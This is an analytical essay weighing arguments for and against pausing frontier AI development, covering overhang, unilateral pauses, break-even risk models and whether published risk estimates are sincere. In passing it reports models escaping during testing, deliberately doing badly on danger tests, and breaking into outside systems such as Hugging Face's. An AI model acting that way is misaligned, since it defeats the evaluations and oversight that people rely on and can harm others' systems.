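Nora and Luis disagreed about whether a coordinated pause could succeed, but both assumed that a successful one would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 8%. Many people would dispute the 8%. Someone who thinks a successful pause would lower the risk only to 19% has little reason to campaign for one, and someone who thinks it would raise the risk to 25% has a reason to campaign against it, even if every government were ready to sign.

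### What people could do with the time

At each stage of AI development, researchers have to learn enough to make the next, more capable models safe. If they ever need longer than they have, the next models could destroy humanity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that people who admit researchers could run out of time but rule out slowing down are in effect planning to die if that happens. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. He cares most about "building the brakes", so that humanity can stop if the evidence gets worse.

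How long a pause would have to last depends on how far researchers are from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland doubts that researchers are within even a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, they need a much longer delay than Amodei's proposal would provide.

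Institutions could also use the time to adapt. Vitalik Buterin describes a common worry that even AI that never takes over will soon cause problems in cybersecurity, biosecurity and politics, and that society will need much longer to adapt to them. A pause would also let voters and legislatures take part in a decision that a few companies now make. Some people who worry about AI are nervous about involving the public, because they can't predict what it would demand. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, complains in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that some people treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that someone might awaken, and she thinks the danger of involving it is small.

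A pause would not lower the risk by itself. If companies stopped training for two years and nobody built better institutions or learned much about alignment, humanity would face the same danger two years later.

### Whether progress would jump when a pause ended

Factories could keep making AI chips during a pause on training. If the computing power available to a lab tripled every year, a lab coming out of a two-year pause could train its next model with nine times as much as it used for its last. People call this accumulated computing power a computing overhang. Without the pause, the lab would have reached that level in smaller steps and might have learned of dangers from the models in between. Better training methods, which researchers could work out on small models during the pause, would make the jump larger.

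Governments could reduce the jump by ending the pause gradually, raising the limit on the largest training run a little at a time. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train bigger models. They would still need plenty, because they could keep running their existing models for customers, as Scott Alexander notes in his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, and they could switch those chips to training on the day the pause ended. But even a full jump would only take AI to where it would have been by that date without a pause, so the pause would have removed some warnings without making the danger arrive sooner.

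Another version of the objection is that a pause could shorten the last years before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers can study the most capable models and get the most help from them. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Belrose, suggests this could happen if progress partly catches up after the pause, even though powerful AI would still arrive later.

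Suppose that, without a pause, AI would become very useful for safety research in two years and dangerous in four. Suppose also that a two-year pause would make progress a third faster once it resumed.

| Plan | Years before AI is very useful for safety research | Years between useful and dangerous AI | Total years before danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-year pause now | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
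| Two-year pause once AI is useful | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Pausing now adds a year and a half of ordinary research but removes half a year of research with useful AI. That is worthwhile unless a year of research with useful AI accomplishes more than three years without it. Pausing once AI is useful is better than either pausing now or not pausing.

In 2023 this was a decent argument for delaying a pause. It is much weaker now if today's models are already useful for safety research, because a pause that started today would give researchers more time with useful models rather than less. Amodei himself calls today's models a gold mine for such research. Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers learn by testing their methods on increasingly capable systems. That is still true of problems that appear only in stronger models,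 but researchers would have far more to study during a pause now than in 2023.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht objects that a pause would gamble with a fairly good situation. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to him, lists what he thinks is going well: there is hardly any computing overhang, several developers are competing, and democracies control the chip supply chain. He compares a pause to drawing a new future at random, which would probably be worse than the present situation. But most of the same companies, chip factories and governments would probably still be there after a two-year pause, so the outcome would not be very random. Leicht's worry makes more sense for a pause of ten or fifteen years, during which China might start making its own advanced chips.

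### Who gains ground during a pause

If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones catch up. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that this could make everyone less safe. A company can reduce the danger by monitoring its models more closely during training, or by delaying when something looks risky. Both take money and time, which a company can best spare when it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused and lost their lead, Decker expects companies would take more risks.

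The objection that leading developers would lose their lead is a good one against a pause that binds only some developers. A coordinated pause would stop the followers too, so the leaders would stay ahead. The opponent of a pause in Alexander's dialogue misses this distinction and keeps answering that China would race ahead, even though the supporter repeatedly says that China would also have to stop.

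Leicht has a better version of the objection. He expects politicians to pass a "second best" pause that binds only their own country and lacks essential measures such as export controls, and he thinks such a pause would be worse than none. People who campaign for a good treaty can't choose what a legislature does with their support. Nora should therefore count a bad national pause among the ways her campaign could fail, and ask whether it would raise the risk by more than the four points she has allowed for failure.

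Even a global pause would help cheaters more the longer it lasted. Carlsmith notes that any computing power outside the agreement would become more potent as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a secret project with 1% of a leading lab's computing power could match what that lab can do today in a little over four years. The project would need access to the best methods, and these would improve more slowly if the pause kept most researchers from working on them. Still, a three-year pause is safer from this problem than a ten-year one, and people who think alignment will take ten years would need the longer pause.

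### Whether a pause might never end

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments lift some moratoriums quickly and write others into law as lasting bans. Biologists agreed to stop some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, and the US government stopped funding research that makes certain viruses more dangerous in 2014. Both halts ended within a few years, but a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over American land lasted more than half a century. Barnett thinks a push for a pause with no clear end could produce a permanent one, and that this would probably do more harm than good. He later co-founded Mechanize, an AI company that also sponsored Decker's post. Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.

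Demand for AI looks more like demand for recombinant DNA than for supersonic flight. Many scientists and companies wanted to work with recombinant DNA, and they agreed on safety rules that let them resume. Few airlines wanted supersonic aircraft, so there was little pressure to lift the ban. A permanent halt to AI would have to withstand pressure from companies that expect to earn trillions of dollars and from governments that want its military uses. The campaigner Holly Elmore wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that humanity will very probably build artificial general intelligence eventually, unless another catastrophe sets civilisation back.

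Grace agrees that a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and says the opposite view seems "kind of crazy" to her. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as good as its supporters think, she argues, people won't forget about it. She also objects that those who fear a permanent pause trust themselves far more than they trust the people who would decide later. One answer is that a law can outlast the reasons for it even when nobody chooses to keep it, as the ban on supersonic flight did.

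Grace argues more broadly that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. She considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule next to those of under-regulation. She also isn't very worried about badly designed rules, because they would usually slow AI down by accident.

Grace's claim is persuasive if a mistaken pause mainly causes delay, since humanity can recover from building superintelligence ten years late but not from extinction. Leicht and Decker, however, think that some pauses would increase the chance of extinction by letting careless developers take the lead. If they are right about a particular pause, that pause also risks extinction, so Grace's comparison doesn't justify it. Her argument is a much better reason to accept a pause that is too long than one that is too narrow.

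Three weeks after Grace's post, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argued nearly the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. wolajacy thinks that AI progress depends on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and on a huge growth in investment, which in turn depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. On this view, a pause would frighten off investors, who would be hard to win back. It would therefore probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress, and humanity may never get such a good chance again. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

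The argument about investment is plausible, but it doesn't justify "never". Moore's law would continue without the investors, as wolajacy accepts. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall to a hundredth in about 17 years, and a much smaller company could afford a training run that now needs a giant one. AI has also had at least two winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and investors returned after both. So wolajacy gives a good reason to expect a pause to last longer than its supporters intend, which Grace would consider a small drawback. Someone who thinks the delay itself is a disaster, because people would die without the cures AI might bring, would still object to a 17-year pause.

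The overhang and winter objections also rest on opposite predictions. If investors keep buying chips during a pause, progress could jump when it ends. If they lose interest, progress could be slow for decades. An opponent of a pause can worry about both outcomes but can't count both harms in full.

### Other dangers while AI waits

Nuclear weapons and pandemics would remain threats during a pause on AI, and a safe superintelligence might help prevent both. If all threats other than AI together had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, waiting ten years would carry a risk of about one percentage point. A pause would be worth that risk if it lowered the risk from AI by 12 points, as Nora and Luis assume, but not if the reduction were only half a point. Criminals and hostile states would also go on misusing existing models during a pause, but without one they would have stronger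 models to misuse.

Belrose thinks that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Carlsmith's central worry is that many kinds of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise control of AI development, especially if the same institutions also approved new models. That approval would be hard to organise unless the participating countries shared sensitive technology. They could postpone this problem by stopping all development, but he warns that they might soon have to solve it if they couldn't make the halt last.

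Inspecting a few hundred data centres would fall far short of tyranny. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants around the world for decades, and this has not led to tyranny. But as training methods improved, smaller computers would become dangerous, and inspectors would have to check more of them. Belrose's fear of tyranny is therefore much more reasonable for a 30-year pause than for a three-year one. An unrestrained race could also end in tyranny, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else.

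### Pausing when agreed danger signs appear

Many people who accept the case for a pause would rather wait. Around 2023, some proposed that developers and governments agree in advance on signs of danger, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, and pause development when a model showed them. Supporters of this proposal also called it a conditional pause, though it depends on what AI can do rather than on whether other developers stop.

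The proposal would give safety researchers stronger models to study during the pause, and companies might agree more readily to a halt that cost them nothing yet. Decker, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, could also accept it more easily than a halt today. *AI pause the case for ASAP* reports two other reasons people give for waiting. The public might turn against AI safety if a pause came early and nothing bad happened, and the world might have a limited amount of "pausing credit" that it would be foolish to spend too soon.

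That essay calls all these reasons very questionable. The willingness to pause may not be fixed, since a first pause would give companies and inspectors practice and could make a second easier. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using new models for research, partly because it would provide such practice.

Waiting for a danger sign also works only if someone notices it in time. A model might escape during training or testing, before anyone saw the results. It might also deliberately do badly on the test, which is harder to rule out now that models often detect when researchers are testing them. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause partly because such signs were hard to interpret.

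Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold but lack better safeguards. Measuring computing power is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But such a limit applies to harmless and dangerous research alike, so companies have more reason to resist it.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* discusses the view that those worried about AI should stop developing it without waiting for others ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). As Mowshowitz quotes it, the position applies to countries, companies and their staff. It holds that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if it expects others to continue, and that even employees who work on alignment should quit.

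Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants people to prepare for Plan C, in which there is no global pause. Plan C goes better if the companies near the front care about alignment, whereas Plan A depends on an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to verify a deal. Alexander thinks that when careful companies and employees leave the race, they badly damage Plan C for the sake of Plan A, and harm Plan A's chances too. He allows that SURA could make sense to someone who thinks that alignment is nearly hopeless without a global pause, that racing is wrong whatever the consequences or uses up valuable time, or that resignations do a lot to raise awareness.

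The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the difficulty of alignment. In it, careful people leaving the race would raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%. This assumption favours SURA, and Alexander rejects it.

| | Careful people stay | Careful people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global pause | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause | 92% | 92% |
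| Chance without one, if alignment is manageable | 75% | 70% |
| Chance without one, if alignment is nearly hopeless | 10% | 8% |
| Overall chance, if alignment is manageable | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Overall chance, if alignment is nearly hopeless | 18.2% | 20.6% |

If alignment is manageable, humanity has a good chance of surviving without a pause. Leaving reduces that chance, which lowers the overall odds of survival by 3.4 percentage points. If alignment is nearly hopeless, that chance is already small, so leaving does little harm, and making a pause more likely adds 2.4 points. A person who accepted every other number in the table could still switch sides after changing their mind about alignment.

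Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that humanity may have to survive without a global pause. He disagrees with Alexander about how much harm SURA does. He accepts that the remaining race could be more dangerous if every careful company and researcher stopped. But he expects that a reasonable number of people quitting and speaking out would help overall, perhaps even without a pause.

Plan C includes its own pause. The careful companies would first extend their lead. When AI was about to become dangerously powerful, they would stop together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before a careless rival caught up. Buterin complained that this amounts to racing. In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander wrote that a pause among the most safety-minded companies is his second choice, after a global pause. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on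 one.

### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause, and writes that Alexander admits this deep in his post. In the limited pause Irving defends, a lab moves its capabilities staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The lab therefore keeps its alignment researchers and its income, and doesn't have to drop out of the race permanently. Most of Alexander's objections to SURA don't apply to such a pause.

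Anthropic had already raised the standard objection to one company halting alone when it warned in June 2026 that unilateral slowdowns could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Irving's lab would run this risk only until it gave up waiting and resumed development, but by then its lead would be smaller or gone.

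Irving and Alexander still disagree about who should move first. Alexander thinks it is easier to ask a company to promise to stop if others stop than to ask it to pause alone, since the promise carries less risk for the company. Irving answers that the promise isn't simply easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. A lab that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as other companies and countries join.

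Irving's plan doesn't entirely avoid the ambiguity. If a rival had delayed one large training run three months into the pause but continued its smaller experiments, the lab would have to decide whether that counted as following. Under Irving's plan, the lab would already have stopped training while it decided, whereas a company that had made only a conditional promise would still be training. Commercial pressure could still push the lab to resolve the doubt by resuming training.

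They also differ over how to use a careful company's lead. Alexander would save it for a pause near the end, when safety work might matter most. Another pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic, which the post takes to be following a similar plan, will probably have less than a month's lead by then. If so, Alexander's late pause would allow only a few weeks of safety work, and Anthropic would lose little by pausing for those weeks now to see whether other labs followed. It would have much more to lose if its lead were a year. But even with a short lead, a lab that waited many months for others to join could fall far behind, so Irving's plan works best if the lab sets a date for deciding whether to resume.

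## How much risk is acceptable, and for what gain

Two people could agree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much their own work adds to the risk and what a pause would achieve, and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Perhaps the people who build AI tolerate more risk than the people who want to stop it, or expect greater benefits from it.

### The break-even point

Suppose humanity can either build superintelligence now or choose something safe instead. Let p be the chance that building it ends in catastrophe. Let G be how much better than the safe choice things would be if it went well, and L how much worse they would be if it didn't. Building is the better bet if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

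(1 − p) × G > p × L

which rearranges to

p < G/(G + L)

| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 25% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Say Ruth and Omar both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Ruth thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as success would be good, so she would build the AI. Omar thinks it would be nine times as bad, so he wouldn't. New evidence about AI safety would lead them to the same choice only if it moved their shared estimate below 10% or above 25%.

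Like the plane analogy, the formula leaves out what rivals would do, so it suits a decision by humanity as a whole much better than a decision by one lab.

It also leaves out the option of waiting, which matters more. Suppose five more years of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefits. In units of G, Ruth can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from building now and 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51 from waiting. The 20% risk is below her limit, so she would rather build now than never, but she would do much better to wait.

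### What people count as gain and loss

Amodei expects large gains from AI. In his September essay, he writes that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy. His reasons are partly personal. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% over the next three or four years. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that he says doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He told an interviewer that he came to see AI as the only way to solve problems in biology that were "beyond human scale".

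His father's death is a good reason to count every year of delay as harmful, but a weaker reason to accept a large risk of killing everyone, because the cure that came too late for his father endangered only the patients who took it.

In counting what would be lost, critics start with the eight billion people now alive. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. Others also count everyone who might live later. One conservative estimate puts that at 10¹⁶ people, which raises the expected deaths from the same chance to ten billion. Häggström has some sympathy for that argument but now thinks it is an impractical detour, since the people in danger include his readers and their families.

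Many critics believe in the benefits too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he calls "now or never" a false choice. If careful work could bring the benefits later, a failed attempt now would destroy them too, so they belong in L. In the meantime, he writes, gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrower AI tools could help the sick. He also recommends preserving people's brains after death, which is much more speculative because nobody has ever revived one.

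Yudkowsky's position doesn't require unusual risk aversion. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely would need the potential gain to be 19 times as large as the loss to justify building advanced AI.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

How large G can be depends heavily on how much people who already have plenty value extra wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines that humanity either adopts advanced AI, with a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption per person grows by 10% a year. Jones values a year of life in America at about six times what the average person consumes in a year.

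He would adopt AI if the chance of extinction is below

1 − U₀/U₁

where U₀ is humanity's total well-being without AI and U₁ is its total well-being if AI goes well. This is the break-even formula again. Jones counts death as zero, so the loss is U₀ and the gain is U₁ − U₀.

How much risk is acceptable then depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they are. At 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With Jones's figures and a coefficient of 2, a year of unlimited consumption is only a sixth better than a year of average American life today.

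| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The percentages are the highest chances of extinction worth accepting. If AI only makes people richer, someone with a coefficient of 2 should refuse any risk above about 5%, and even unlimited wealth would barely raise that limit. If AI also halves the death rate, they should accept a risk of up to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. The cures in Amodei's essay therefore justify far more risk than the economic growth does. Someone who shared Jones's assumptions and expected those cures could accept a 25% chance of extinction.

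In a second version of the model, AI carries a risk of killing everyone each year that people use it. If that risk is 1% a year and the coefficient is 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a coefficient of 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the annual risk is 2%, the best plan with either coefficient is to switch the AI off immediately. Nobody can tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, so the model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for deciding how long to run AI.

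In this model, caring more about the distant future can make people either more or less cautious. If people with a coefficient of 2 give later years much more weight, the highest risk they would accept for unlimited wealth falls from about 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises their limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That increase depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Someone who cared about later generations could prefer to give them safer AI a few decades late.

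Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting for it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds the option of pausing, and after Houlden corrected an error in his code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse than that, so they would accept less risk.

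### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas most people who compare it to a deadly gamble have Russian roulette in mind. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes dramatically.

He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would leave them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life, compared with never building it, if the chance of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

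Those limits are so high because the only alternative considered is never building superintelligence. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also show how long to wait before launch if safety research steadily lowers the risk. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it halves each year, by which time it would be about 3%. So a person could fully accept the surgery comparison and still think it foolish to build at a 20% risk.

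Even the eight-month delay is probably far too short. In the model, one person in 40 dies every year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. In a population of eight billion, that would be nearly 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number Bostrom quotes. Most real people are young enough to survive a short wait. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years. The right answer is still years, but somewhat fewer, because today's population would age during the delay.

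In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from the finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Alexander's plan to save a careful lab's lead for a pause near the end is similar, and both plans are weaker if rivals are only weeks behind.

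Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. When a reader challenged this in the discussion below it, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this was the correct standpoint, or the one he would take all things considered. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers humanity as a whole, and in its model accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. Binder worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept even more risk.

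Ordinary people might accept much less risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

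### What regulators allow for aircraft and reactors

Regulators of other dangerous technologies work with far smaller probabilities. Aircraft designers set a goal of fewer than one accident per ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they assumed that about 100 possible failures could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal among these failures gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists as "extremely improbable".

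A passenger who flew 20 hours a year for ten years would face about a one-in-50,000 chance of an accident if flights met the overall goal of no more than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the same ten years is 5,000 times as large.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep a nearby resident's risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. In a lecture at MIT, Kadak (2008) put this limit at five in ten million per year. A 10% risk of AI catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 20,000 times that limit. Engineers often check reactor designs against simpler targets, which What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives as less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage and one in 100,000 of a large early release of radioactive material.

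The NRC describes its safety goals as goals, not limits. A new licensing route for advanced reactors, which took effect in April 2026, also gives developers more freedom in reactor design. They must still build robust models of the risks and show that their designs meet safety criteria, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. No frontier lab could produce a comparable calculation of the risks from a superintelligence.

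An AI builder could fairly object that a slightly riskier aeroplane offers passengers very little, whereas AI might cure their diseases. Doctors accept much larger risks when the gain is large enough. A bone marrow transplant from a donor kills very roughly one patient in ten within a year, and doctors still offer it to people with leukaemia who would probably die without it. But each of those patients agrees to the transplant, whereas nobody asks a nuclear reactor's neighbours individually, and regulators allow them to be exposed to only a tiny risk.

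### Risks that people take and risks that others impose

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first, while the AI companies have not asked the world's eight billion people. The first nuclear test is a precedent, since it went ahead in 1945 without the public's consent even though physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable".

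Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, which hardly any large project could survive. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he sets the threshold at a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and a majority could still impose the risk on everyone else. Even so, the vote would provide a much better mandate than a company's board can.

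People also have different amounts at stake. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom's method would have someone with eight years left accept up to a 71% risk of catastrophe, and someone with 60 years left accept up to 25%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster. His comparison to surgery obscures this conflict of interest, because a patient who chooses a risky operation doesn't put other patients at risk.

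The builders' best reply is that not building AI also causes losses, and that nobody has asked dying patients whether they are willing to wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay could mean up to 62 million deaths that AI might have prevented. People who describe a pause as the safe option often ignore this possibility.

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of humanity. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it launched, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would be expected to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. And sick people might not want to take that risk. Yudkowsky notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked them whether they would put their families in severe danger for a possible cure.

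### Whether builders say they accept the gamble

If people built AI because they were more willing to take risks, some of them might say that ending disease is worth a 20% chance of extinction. Bostrom and wolajacy come fairly close to saying this, but neither runs an AI lab.

Amodei doesn't say that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, although a TechRadar reporter summed up his position that way in 2025. In his September essay, he calls building AI too fast "reckless" and argues that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He wants to reduce the risk before AI becomes much more powerful, and he would slow down further if others did. He sees the size of the potential benefits as a reason to be careful as well as a reason to build. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that he warns about AI "because we can have such a good world if we get everything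 right".

Musk's answer about the rocket sounds more like a taste for risk, but the reason he gave was that he couldn't stop AI anyway. Altman calls the risk very low, so he doesn't need an unusual tolerance for it.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. He put his own at 2%, according to Häggström, who warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Aaronson's limit is well below the 10% to 25% that Musk and Amodei have given, although their figures may cover more than extinction.

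Häggström also speculates that the companies' leaders keep going because of the replaceability argument, trust in their own company over its rivals, confidence that they can solve alignment in time, and commercial incentives. A leader could have any of these motives without thinking that the benefits justify a large chance of extinction. But an executive who did think so would have strong reasons not to say it in public.

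## Whether the stated numbers are beliefs people act on or public messages

People other than executives also have reasons to say something different from what they believe about AI risk. If the published numbers are mostly messages to an audience, two people who both say 10% may have different beliefs, which would make it less puzzling that they act differently.

An action-guiding credence is an estimate that a person uses, at least roughly, to decide what to do. We can't observe one directly, but we can test for it in four ways. The person should give about the same number to investors, senators and journalists. The number should change when something surprising happens. It should fit the person's other forecasts, so someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 20% can't put extinction by 2100 at 15%. And it should affect the person's choices, even when that means giving something up.

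A number that fails these tests may be meant to alarm or reassure people, or to show that the speaker belongs among those who take the subject seriously. It may also be a way of saying "I don't know, but the risk isn't negligible". A public message can still be sincere. Amodei wrote in his January essay that he was trying to jolt people awake, but that doesn't show that he exaggerated.

### The charge of marketing

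Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. Fortune (2026) describes the same suspicion that AI companies in general talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. A customer might infer that software capable of ending civilisation can also do routine work such as accounting.

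When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause, Futurism called the timing convenient, because the company had just become the most valuable AI start-up and a pause would have secured its lead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's post a "bait and switch". He wrote that it raised the fear of losing control of AI, but the company had shown only faster coding under human control. His complaint was reasonable in June but is weaker now, because in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic has reported similar intrusions by its own models.

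The marketing theory explains some warnings much better than others. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing safety. A general warning that AI is dangerous helps a careful company sell its products. The theory is worse at explaining Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because that admission does not help sales.

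In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport harshly criticizes the AI companies but doesn't think the numbers are marketing. He believes Hubinger and Marks mean what they say, and he guesses that an ideology of salvation through technology drives the companies, but he can't accept that they carry on. He thinks the danger comes from one kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools that runs for days without supervision, and that the companies could stop developing it with essentially no effect on their projected revenue.

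If that were true, it would be strong evidence that the companies don't believe their own warnings, because they would be refusing a way to reduce the risk that required almost no sacrifice. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering prospectus Anthropic gave investors as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. Newport also writes that the Anthropic engineers said they had no interest in stopping, although Marks had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development.

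### The charge of seeking favourable rules

A second suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the law to benefit themselves at the expense of rivals or the public. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) shares many of Amodei's concerns but strongly opposes his conclusions. He objects to the idea that models trained on everybody's data are so dangerous that a few American corporations should decide who can use them. He would rather force companies to release their models' weights so that anyone could run them, and he is grateful to the Chinese developers who already release theirs.

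The charge that Anthropic uses the law to keep out competitors fits poorly with its support for SB 53. The heaviest duties in that California law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they hardly affect start-ups. A company trying to keep out competitors would probably favour rules that small companies can't afford to follow. The charge fits Anthropic's policies on China better, because export controls and measures against distillation would hold back the companies that give away the strongest free alternatives to Claude. Amodei has a security argument for both policies, but they also protect his business.

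Other critics complain that Anthropic wants too little regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a post accusing the company of lobbying against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm has occurred, while claiming to support robust oversight. If this is accurate, Anthropic can't simply be exaggerating the danger to bring in heavy regulation. It would instead be inconsistent between audiences, giving the public graver warnings than its lobbying reflects.

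### The charge that insiders say too little

Coxon claims that executives soften in public what they fear in private, which implies that the published numbers are too low. In a thread that Nolan reported on, Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, which supports Coxon's claim. But neither man named an executive or described a private conversation, so outsiders can't check what they say.

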